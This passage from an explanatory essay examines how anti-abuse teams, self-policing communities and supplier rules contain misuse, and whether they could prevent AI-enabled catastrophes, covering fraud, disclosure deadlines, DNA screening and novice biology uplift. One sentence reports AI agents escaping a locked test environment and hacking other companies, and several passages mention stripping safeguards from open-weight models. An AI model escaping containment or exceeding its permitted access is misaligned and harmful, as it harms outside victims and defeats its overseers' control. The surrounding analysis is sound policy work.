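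Filing more reports doesn't seem to help anti-abuse teams keep up with automated abuse. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) covers 28 European Union countries, where the number of reports per person more than tripled on average between 2006 and 2014. More reports were associated with more convictions, but the association disappeared once the analysis accounted for lasting differences between countries and the general trend over time.

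Banks probably report almost anything because they risk a fine for failing to report a crime but face no penalty for a useless report. Investigators then have to find the few valuable reports among thousands of worthless ones. Jensen and colleagues discuss this problem, which is known as crying wolf. Any law that fined AI companies for unreported misuse could have the same result.

Banks also earn money from the customers they are supposed to catch, which can lead them to spend too little on monitoring even when they could detect the abuse. TD Bank pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy in 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). American prosecutors said the bank had held down its compliance budget and left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for about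 six years.

Excessive caution by banks harms innocent customers. Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes a retired woman whose bank closed her account after someone stole her identity and deposited a $10,000 cheque. She couldn't receive her pension payments, and no other bank in Maryland would take her. She needed a lawyer and 16 months to clear her name, and the bank never explained what it had done.

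### What separates the successes

The same bank can be good at stopping card fraud and bad at stopping money laundering, so skill and technology can't fully explain the difference. The conditions the teams work under explain more of it.

| Work | Can the team see the abuse? | Does its employer lose by missing it? | How soon does it learn of a miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Yes | Yes, it usually refunds the customer | Days or weeks, when the customer complains |
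| Spam | Yes | Yes, users may leave | Often within hours, when recipients report it |
| Authorised scams | The payment, but not the conversation | It depends on the country | Weeks, or years for investment scams |
| Money laundering | Only the part in its own accounts | Only if a regulator fines it | Rarely |
| Scam adverts on social media | Yes | Little, and it earns money from the adverts | Slowly, because victims complain to their bank |

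Meta's scam adverts show how much an anti-abuse team's work depends on its employer's interests. Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to internal documents, Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. The team that vetted suspicious advertisers reportedly could not take action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue. Meta called the 10% a rough overestimate and said the 0.15% was not a hard limit. If the documents are even roughly right, better detection software would have achieved little unless the team was allowed to act on what the software found.

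Faster feedback can also help. When UK Finance shared banks' intelligence about scams with a large platform, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts. UK Finance represents banks and wants technology companies to pay more of the cost of fraud, so it has an interest in the result. But it is plausible that the intelligence helped, because banks hear from victims who never contact the platform.

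### A tenfold rise in alerts

Even a team with good incentives can run out of people. The number of alerts that its staff must handle is:

alerts for people = total alerts × (1 − share that automation settles)

Suppose a large platform gets 10 million alerts a day and automation settles 99.9% of them, leaving 10,000 for people. If each takes ten minutes, the platform needs about 210 reviewers working eight-hour days. If AI lets attackers produce ten times as much abuse, people have to handle 100,000 alerts a day, and the platform needs about 2,100 reviewers.

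The platform could avoid hiring them if automation settled 99.99% of alerts. To reach that rate, the software would have to settle nine out of ten of the alerts it now passes to people, which are the hardest ones.

The software can also settle alerts incorrectly. If it wrongly blocks one legitimate user for every 10,000 alerts, 100 million alerts a day lead to 10,000 wrongly blocked users. If half of them appeal, staff have 5,000 more cases a day. A company can reduce that number by making appeals difficult, but then its customers suffer for its mistakes, as the woman in Maryland did.

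Grouping alerts is a better way to save labour. If 50,000 alerts come from one campaign, an investigator can deal with them all in one decision. AI makes grouping harder because attackers can use it to word each message differently, but the messages may still lead to the same bank account, web server or seller of phone numbers. An investigator who finds that shared link can stop messages the attacker hasn't sent yet.

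AI can also speed up each review by gathering the evidence. If that cuts the average review from ten minutes to two, the platform needs about 420 people for 100,000 alerts. But reviewers who see only an AI-written summary are likely to repeat its mistakes, so they need access to the original evidence. The platform should also have people check a random sample of alerts without the summary.

An attacker may also flood a team with obvious, low-effort abuse to hide one valuable attack. Ranking alerts by expected loss helps if the valuable attack gets a high score. Delaying transactions also helps. British banks can now hold a suspicious payment for up to about three extra days, which gives an investigator time to reach the customer.

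Abuse has so far grown much less than tenfold, at least in British banking. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, counted 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine British financial institutions, according to UK Finance. At that rate, attempts would grow tenfold in about five years. Banks could adapt to such gradual growth, but a sudden jump after the release of a more capable model would be harder to handle.

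### Investigators at AI companies

The developer of a closed AI model can catch criminals while they are still drafting messages or testing code. Anthropic (2025) describes a threat-intelligence team whose cases in August 2025 included a romance-scam bot and services that created false identities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking and fraud to surveillance and biological misuse. The company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, alerted the authorities and other companies.

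These reports show that anti-abuse teams stop some serious abuse, but not what share of it. Anthropic said its 2026 cases were the "most notable and novel" it had found, not typical misuse, WDBO reported. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. It included only banned accounts with enough detail to study, and how many malicious accounts it missed is unknown.

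British banks can work out that they stop 70p in every £1 of attempted theft because customers report the thefts they miss. AI companies don't get these reports, because someone who loses money to an AI-written scam complains to a bank and can't tell which model wrote the messages. AI companies also bear little of the loss, although bad publicity and lawsuits give them some reason to care. Their anti-abuse teams have a better view of the abuse than most, but they have weaker incentives and get slower feedback than a bank's card fraud team.

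An AI company may see only one step of a malicious operation, and that step may look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that malicious activity is seldom confined to one platform and that some people use different AI models for different parts of an operation. OpenAI's earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

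Sharing information would help AI companies with this problem, as it helps banks. British banks shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, but UK Finance credits them with savings of only £4.9 million, or about £5 per record. AI companies should therefore expect most shared leads to be worth little, and would need to process them cheaply. They would also need safeguards for innocent users, since a false accusation on one service could spread to others.

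Anti-abuse teams can also struggle to match the speed of automated attacks. In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations. Anthropic's investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they found them. Ten days is quick for a human investigation but slow against software that can send several requests a second. Automatic suspension would be faster, but it would sometimes block legitimate security testers, who send similar requests.

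### Who can watch a downloaded model?

A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private machine must still reach a victim and usually collect money. Companies involved in those steps can do some of the monitoring.

Some criminals will need to rent computers, because the largest open-weight models don't fit on ordinary ones. A company that runs such a model as a service can monitor prompts, just as the developer of a closed model can. A company that only rents out machines can see who is paying and how much computing they use, but usually not what they ask the model. Hospitals and banks rent machines partly for that privacy. The rental company can still check customers' identities and investigate when a victim traces an attack to its network.

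Criminals can get around this by choosing a less careful company. In the spam trade, Levchenko and colleagues found thousands of hosting providers, and some that resisted complaints charged as little as $30 a month. Machines powerful enough for a large AI model are scarcer and more expensive, so checks by the companies that own them should work better than checks on web hosting did. The checks won't affect criminals who use stolen computing power or a smaller model that runs at home.

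Payment firms can see money move regardless of which AI model a criminal used. In 2025, British banks disrupted 12,438 money mules, people who let criminals pass money through their accounts. The banks also receive live signals from mobile networks, which can help them recognise when a scammer is coaching a customer over the phone. Payment monitoring is probably the best replacement for a developer's monitoring when the motive is profit, but it is no use against a spy or saboteur who isn't seeking money.

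A target such as a bank or hospital sees attacks on its own network, suffers the losses and often finds out quickly when a safeguard has failed. If it can afford a team, it therefore meets the conditions for good anti-abuse work better than an AI developer does. A dental practice or village school can't afford one, so it depends on its email provider, its bank and whoever maintains its computers.

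Small organisations could share an anti-abuse team, much as British banks jointly fund a police unit that investigates payment crime. A few hundred dental practices could pay for analysts who watch their networks day and night and, when one practice is attacked, warn the rest. The analysts would need permission to disconnect an infected computer without waiting for its owner, because an automated attack could spread through a practice before anyone arrived in the morning.

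## When do technical communities police themselves?

Radio amateurs, security researchers and biologists do much of their own policing unpaid, whereas dental practices that share an anti-abuse team pay its analysts. Unpaid policing works best when a community can identify its members, when those members have reputations to lose and want to avoid a government crackdown, and when a regulator will deal with people who ignore warnings. The companies that build leading AI models meet some of these conditions, but people who modify downloaded models meet almost none, so rules for them will mostly have to be enforced through suppliers and the law.

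### Amateur radio

Radio amateurs use equipment that can reach other continents and can drown out a fire crew's radio traffic. In the United States, they must pass an exam on electronics and the rules before they may transmit. Volunteers from the community run the exams, and there are three licence classes, each allowing more frequencies than the one below. The FCC, the communications regulator, gives each licensee a call sign, which they must transmit at least every ten minutes during a conversation, so anyone listening can look up who holds the licence.

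Volunteer monitors trained by ARRL, the national association of radio amateurs, listen for violations. The FCC proposed the present scheme after closing regional offices and cutting field staff, according to ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program*. ARRL told applicants that they must have held a licence for at least three years and have no record of FCC enforcement against them.

An amateur radio operator's first offence usually brings an advisory notice asking them to fix the problem. ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) lists 4,439 hours of monitoring and 11 notices, or about one for every 400 hours. Operators in five places received notices for exceeding what their class of licence allowed. Operators who ignore a notice risk referral to the FCC, which gives the monitors' cases priority and can take away a licence. Referrals are rare. ARRL's *November 2021 Volunteer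 Monitor Program Report* (2021) mentions one, and a record 6,221 hours of monitoring in a month.

Those figures suggest that a polite letter settles most cases. They don't show whether violations became rarer, because the reports include only the violations that monitors noticed.

Some serious cases reach the FCC without going through the monitors. In January 2025, after a complaint from the US Forest Service, the FCC fined a licensed amateur in Idaho $34,000 for transmitting on a frequency that firefighters were using to direct aircraft over a wildfire. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2025), he said he had meant to help. He called himself "comm tech" on the air but also gave his location, and the head of fire operations drove there and told him to stop.

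The threat of losing a licence doesn't deter people who don't have one. ARRL's *June 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Activity Report Released* (2021) records that the monitors referred an Alaskan taxi company to the FCC for using an amateur band. Only the FCC could act against the company. The FCC relies on large fines against unlicensed broadcasters, including one of $920,000 in September 2025. In June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to issue such penalties, although Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) notes that companies need not pay them right away.

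Radio is also easier to police because a transmitter reveals its position whenever someone uses it, whereas a downloaded AI model can run on a private machine without anyone else noticing.

### Deadlines for software companies

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program can report it to the program's maker, publish it or sell it to an attacker. In the 1990s many researchers published the flaws they found, a practice called full disclosure, because software companies often ignored private reports. Publication embarrassed the companies into acting but also alerted criminals to the flaws. The compromise that followed was coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the maker first and keep the details secret until a fix is ready.

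This compromise was weak because the maker chose the disclosure date. Google's researchers worked that way for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software. Project Zero therefore gives makers 90 days to release a fix. It publishes the details 30 days after a fix that meets the deadline, or at the deadline if there is no fix. A maker that is nearly ready can have 14 more days.

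There is good evidence that publishing software flaws speeds up fixes. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For example, raising a company's daily chance of releasing a fix from 1% to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

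Project Zero's own record is consistent with this. By July 2025 it had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws before users had a fix. Schoen (2022) reports that the average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. But the share of fixes that arrived within 90 days hardly changed. Google (2015) put it at 85% for the first 154 fixes, and it was about the same for the 346 from 2019 to 2021. Most of the benefit may have come as soon as there was a deadline. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that makers probably hurry more for Project Zero than for a stranger who sets no deadline.

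Project Zero defends publishing a flaw before there is a fix by arguing that this happens rarely and that turning one of its reports into a working attack takes a lot of skilled labour. Anyone able to do that could usually find another flaw. This argument was strong when skilled labour was scarce, but an open-weight model can now do much of that work cheaply, as the attacks on Firefox showed.

Cheap attacks also make the delay between a public fix and its arrival on users' computers more dangerous. Schoen measured it for browser flaws reported between 2019 and 2021:

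| Browser software | Average days from report to public fix | Average further days until users could install it |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5 | 25 |
| Firefox | 17 | 21 |
| WebKit (used in Apple's Safari) | 12 | 61 |

The 90-day period has a similar problem. It makes sense if the person who reported a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it, but the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that this is no longer true, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. If a dozen people use similar models to search the same program for flaws, several may find the same one within days, and keeping it secret then protects users only from people who haven't looked for it.

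Some maintainers of free software have already stopped keeping flaws secret for long. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Ruano Rincón, 2026) quotes a message in which Willy Tarreau says he now releases fixes at once and leaves unneeded details out of the public notes. Project Zero has kept its disclosure deadline but, in a trial that Willis (2025) announced, now publicly names the affected product within about a week, without describing the flaw.

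### Bug bounties and the flood of reports

A bug bounty pays researchers for each genuine flaw they report. It gives people who might have sold a flaw a legal way to profit from it. Bounties also relied on an unplanned obstacle, the hours of skilled work it took to write a plausible report.

AI removed that obstacle, and maintainers lost time as a result. Daniel Stenberg created curl, a free program that moves data across the internet and comes with every Mac. He closed its bug bounty at the end of January 2026, citing an "explosion in AI slop reports", according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. At Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for others, submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were wrong or of little value.

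Reports kept arriving in large numbers after curl dropped the reward. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, describes moving the reports to a different site and then back a month later, still without payment. According to remarks quoted by Willison (2026), by May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and their quality was higher than ever. Bad reports had almost vanished. Good reports take more work to handle, because a maintainer has to fix a real flaw but can discard nonsense.

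The same imbalance has hurt other bounties. The Internet Bug Bounty, a donor-funded scheme for free software, paused its payouts because people were finding flaws faster than projects could fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, which many websites run on, then stopped paying bounties because it had no money of its own to replace the scheme's, according to Node.js' *Discontinuing Security Bug Bounties*.

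In July 2026 curl's maintainers refused all security reports for a month. They came back rested, and no emergency followed, but Stenberg (2026) admits in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that nobody yet knows whether attackers gained from the break. Since 26 October the project has handled minor flaws in public so that outsiders can help. It keeps serious flaws secret because handling them in public would give attackers a little more time. An Anthropic researcher using the company's scanning service found one serious flaw that could, in rare conditions, have let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and released a fix 29 days after the report.

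In November the same service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five, all minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the weakness it warned about. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that some of the suggested fixes were almost right, but more often a person had to write the fix.

Researchers still follow the norm of warning a software maker about a flaw before publicizing it. But maintainers no longer have enough time to fix the flaws reported to them, so money once spent on finding flaws would now do more good paying people to fix them. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, relays a call for governments and software companies to coordinate repairs on a large scale, which a volunteer community can't do alone.

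### Biologists and DNA suppliers

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. The following year the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, so a scientist who broke them could lose funding.

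The accidents that people feared did not happen. The precautions may have worked, or the experiments may have been safer than they looked. The NIH loosened its rules as evidence for the second explanation grew.

The iGEM competition teaches similar habits to student teams that engineer organisms. Teams describe their plans to safety reviewers, need permission to use organisms not on an approved list, and may not release anything they modified. iGEM can disqualify a team that breaks the rules. That is a mild punishment, but it matters to students who hope to work in the field.

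Several DNA suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members agree to check their customers and the sequences they order. By a common estimate, members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. A supplier outside the consortium can save money by skipping the checks and win customers who don't want to wait. The checks can also fail. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got 36 of 38 suppliers to send them pieces of the 1918 influenza virus.

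AI has begun to strain the checks too. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening programs missed some toxin sequences that AI had redesigned. Before publishing, the team privately warned the programs' makers, as security researchers do. After updates, the programs caught about 97% of the sequences that the team thought most likely to work. The team did not make the toxins, so it could not tell how dangerous the remaining 3% were.

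In December 2024, 38 scientists went further and asked their colleagues never to build mirror life, meaning bacteria made from mirror images of the molecules that all known organisms use. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise these bacteria, so they could spread unchecked. Some of the signatories, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and gave up the goal. The call came at a good time, because such a cell was probably at least a decade away, few laboratories had the skills to make one, and no company was selling a product that depended on it.

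Screening, by contrast, affects an existing industry, and governments have been slow to require it. At the start of 2026, no US federal law required every supplier to screen. A 2024 policy required researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain has voluntary guidance. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, and a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require it.

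### Why members obey

A selfish member will break a rule if:

gain from breaking it > chance of being caught × what the member would lose

Suppose a radio amateur values a licence at $5,000 and has a 10% chance of losing it for an illegal transmission. Any gain below $500 isn't worth the risk. Most amateurs would gain much less than that, so even infrequent monitoring can deter them.

Members don't always have to reveal their legal names. Stenberg points out in *Scrutinize our assessments* that many of the people who report flaws to curl use pseudonyms. A pseudonym is enough if its owner has built a reputation under it. The law also helps separate researchers from criminals. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which gave researchers another reason to behave responsibly.

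| Community | Can others identify members? | What can a member lose? | Does it want to avoid a crackdown? | Who backs its norms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio amateurs | Yes, by call sign | A licence | Yes, it could lose frequencies | The FCC |
| Security researchers | Often only by pseudonym | Credit, payment and legal protection | Yes, under hacking laws | Large software companies and prosecutors |
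| Biologists and DNA suppliers | Usually | Grants, jobs or customers | Yes | Funders, and regulators in part |
| Leading AI developers | Yes | Staff, customers and public trust | Yes, but each also wants to stay ahead | A few new laws |
| Users of open-weight models | Rarely | Very little | Companies do, anonymous users may not care | Almost nobody |

### AI developers

The leading AI developers began restraining releases in 2019. In February, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version because it feared misuse. It then released larger versions in stages. In August, two researchers from Brown University released their own model of the same size as the largest version, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then, so nobody can tell whether waiting prevented any harm.

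Staged release and pre-release safety tests have since become common for closed models. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and gave early access to selected defenders. But a developer's restraint delays wider access to such capabilities only for the months its competitors need to catch up.

Norms are also weaker when breaking them pays well. Suppose delaying a model by three months would cost a company $2 billion in sales if its competitors carried on, but only $200 million if they all waited. Even if every company thought the extra safety was worth $200 million, none would want to delay first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry in these terms. Public criticism would have to cost a company $2 billion to make it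 delay alone, and the radio monitors can't impose a penalty anywhere near that large.

Some of the companies' own employees have asked for help with this problem. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signatories on its first day, all from companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the effort and said it hoped to contribute to government-led work (statement reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

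The letter commits nobody to slowing down, so it is much weaker than the pause before Asilomar. But it shows that many insiders doubt their companies can restrain themselves without outside help. They have good reason to ask a government for that help, because competitors that privately agreed to delay their products might break competition law. Employees also have more influence than most critics, since a company that loses its best researchers will fall behind.

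AI companies have also begun to admit serious accidents. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Such admissions let competitors check for the same weakness. But the hacked companies could have gone public themselves, so the episode is weak evidence that developers would admit to an accident nobody outside had noticed.

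### Users of open-weight models

Like other AI developers, the companies that release open-weight models are publicly identifiable, have customers, and want to avoid a ban. In the summer of 2026, supporters of open weights published a letter defending them. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign it, though the company says it has never called for a ban on such models.

The people who download and modify the models are harder to influence. Someone can remove a model's safeguards, post the result under a new name and disappear. Other users may disapprove, but they can't revoke anything. Many also see removing refusals as a service to legitimate users, so the community doesn't agree on what counts as misconduct. Curl's maintainers can refuse to credit a rude researcher because they control the project, but no one has that control over a model with thousands of copies.

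Safety work by a model's developer addresses only part of the danger. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that training the strongest models is so expensive that safety efforts have focused mainly on a few companies. Outsiders can then make a model more capable by giving it better tools or more computing time for each task. These additions are cheap compared with training, and once someone works out a good design, others can freely copy it. A developer's testing norms may therefore not cover what its model can do a year later.

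### From norms to supplier rules and laws

The obvious objection to self-policing is that the most dangerous people aren't members of the community. A terrorist won't follow iGEM's rules, and a spy agency won't report a flaw to Apple and give it 90 days to fix it.

But practices a community develops for itself can later bind outsiders. After Asilomar, the NIH made scientists' advice a condition of funding, and in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made such rules compulsory for every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded the work. DNA suppliers developed their checks voluntarily, which gives lawmakers a working procedure to copy. A terrorist who ignores biologists' norms may still need to buy from a supplier that follows them. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will similarly require makers of digital products to have a coordinated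 disclosure policy.

AI governance has started along the same path. Goemans and colleagues list the risk frameworks that developers began adopting in 2023 and the laws on developers that followed in the European Union, California and New York. Suppliers could add their own rules. A website that hosts models could refuse those whose developers published no safety tests, and a company that rents out powerful computers could require customers to identify themselves. These rules would not affect copies that people already have, but they would make new ones harder to obtain or run anonymously.

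This reply to the objection depends on having a good chokepoint to attach a norm to, and attaching one takes time. The NIH issued its rules sixteen months after Asilomar. DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009, and lawmakers were still debating a general requirement in 2026. An open-weight model can catch up with a closed one in a few months, so governments would do better to make existing DNA screening compulsory now than to wait for AI developers to agree on norms.

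## Can mechanisms that contain everyday misuse prevent a catastrophe?

Mechanisms that contain everyday misuse can make a catastrophe less likely, mainly by obstructing steps that ordinary criminals and would-be mass killers both have to take. But even excellent safeguards let a few attempts through, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Spam filters, fraud teams and refund rules improved by dealing with millions of small incidents. Nobody can improve pandemic defences such as DNA screening that way, because the attack they guard against has never happened. A good record against fraud is also poor evidence that society is safe from much rarer harms.

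### How many leaks society can afford

Misuse is nuisance-level if it is frequent but each incident is small enough to absorb and learn from. It is catastrophic if a single success does intolerable harm. A useful test is whether society can live with a leak rate above zero. For spam it can, because a filter that misses 0.1% of spam lets through one message in a thousand, which the recipient deletes. For an engineered pandemic, what matters is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds:

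chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

Here *q* is the leak rate and *N* is the number of serious attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *q*, so (1 − *q*)ᴺ is the chance that they all fail. With a leak rate of 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, the chance of a disaster is 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a leak rate of about 0.001%.

| Leak rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
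|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Nobody knows how many serious attempts to expect. A thousand attempts to start a pandemic would be far more than the number on record, though AI could lead more people to believe they have a chance of succeeding.

The formula also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that a safeguard has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that lets everyone through, and otherwise stops everyone. Its average leak rate is still 0.1%, but the chance that anyone succeeds is only 0.1%, however many people try. Real safeguards fall somewhere between these two cases. If attackers share what they learn, the leak rate rises with each attempt.

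A leak rate of 1 in 100,000 is also very hard to demonstrate. To be 95% sure of it, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. They could automate that many attempts against an AI filter, but the result would cover only the kinds of attack they had thought of.

### Ten steps to a disaster

These figures assume that an attempt is a single event, but a catastrophic attack takes many steps, and defenders can obstruct each one. Someone who wants to start a pandemic needs a suitable virus, materials, a laboratory, the skill to produce the virus and a way to release it, and must avoid arrest throughout. If an attack has ten steps and the attacker has an 80% chance of completing each, the whole attack succeeds only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 50% per step, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so ten obstacles that each stop half of attempts can protect as well as a single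 safeguard that stops 99.9% of them.

This is a good reason for hope, but AI help worsens both calculations. A modest improvement at every step has a large combined effect. If AI raises the chance of completing each step from 80% to 95%, the chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 60%. AI may also increase the number of people who try. If 100 groups each have a 50% chance of completing each of ten steps, there is a 9% chance that at least one group succeeds and causes a disaster. If AI raises the chance per step to 60% and doubles the number of groups, that chance rises to 70%.

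But AI doesn't help equally at every step. If it raises the chance of success to 95% at nine of the steps, but a strict supplier check holds the tenth to 5%, the attacker succeeds about 3% of the time. One obstacle that AI can't remove, such as effective DNA screening, can offset a lot of help at other steps.

Repeated attempts weaken this defence. An attacker who has an 80% chance at each step and can try each one three times completes all ten steps 92% of the time. Obstacles therefore protect best when an attacker who fails loses something, such as money, scarce material or liberty. Attackers also differ in skill. A trained virologist with a 98% chance at each step would succeed 82% of the time, regardless of how the average attacker did.

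### How much AI helps novices in a laboratory

AI already does well at the steps that require only knowledge. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and better than experts. But making a virus also takes hands-on skill, which is harder to learn from text.

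The best evidence on those skills comes from a trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and could retry a task as often as they liked.

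Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. AI helped most with growing human cells, where 69% of its users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. It was less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

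Participants with AI got further in almost every procedure, even when they didn't finish, so the trial does not show that AI was useless. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The range is wide because far fewer of the internet group completed the central tasks than the nearly 19% the researchers had expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

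It is also hard to apply the result to a real attack. Unlike the participants, an attacker would have to buy materials and set up a laboratory. But a determined attacker could also spend more than eight weeks, find skilled partners or already be an expert. Today's best open-weight models are well ahead of those in the trial in general ability, and anyone can remove their safeguards. The trial is therefore good evidence that the need for hands-on skill was a real obstacle in mid-2025, but weak evidence that it still is.

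A large improvement in laboratory skill might not raise the risk of an outbreak by the same amount. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. Their estimate is only an opinion, but it is consistent with the ten-step calculation, since laboratory skill is one obstacle among several.

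### When does a developer call its model dangerous?

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In the ten-step calculation, a CB-1 model improves an amateur's chances at several steps, while a CB-2 model could remove the step where nearly everyone fails.

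Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and hacking safeguards, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model above CB-1 but below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

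Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Results are also hard to compare over time, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold for novel weapons in August.

A company has an interest in finding its own product safe enough to sell, so the admission about CB-1 is more credible than the judgement about CB-2. If open-weight models trail closed ones by only months in biology, as they do in hacking, a model above CB-1 may be available in 2027 for anyone to download, not only approved users.

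### What might terrorists do with AI?

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has failed and try to work out why. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

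Stephen Casper, one of its authors, explained the reasoning in an interview with the *Harvard Gazette* (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). He defined a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use similar thresholds. Casper expects that a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

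Governments can use that prediction to decide where to look, but it would be hard to disprove. After an attack, people will be tempted to call any closed model that helped the attacker "poorly safeguarded". The prediction would be more useful if everyone had agreed beforehand on a standard for good safeguards. A pre-mortem also describes how an attack could happen without showing how likely it is.

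Terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools that are easy to adapt, and many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. This is some reason to doubt that terrorists will choose exotic weapons, so the number of serious attempts to cause a pandemic may stay small.

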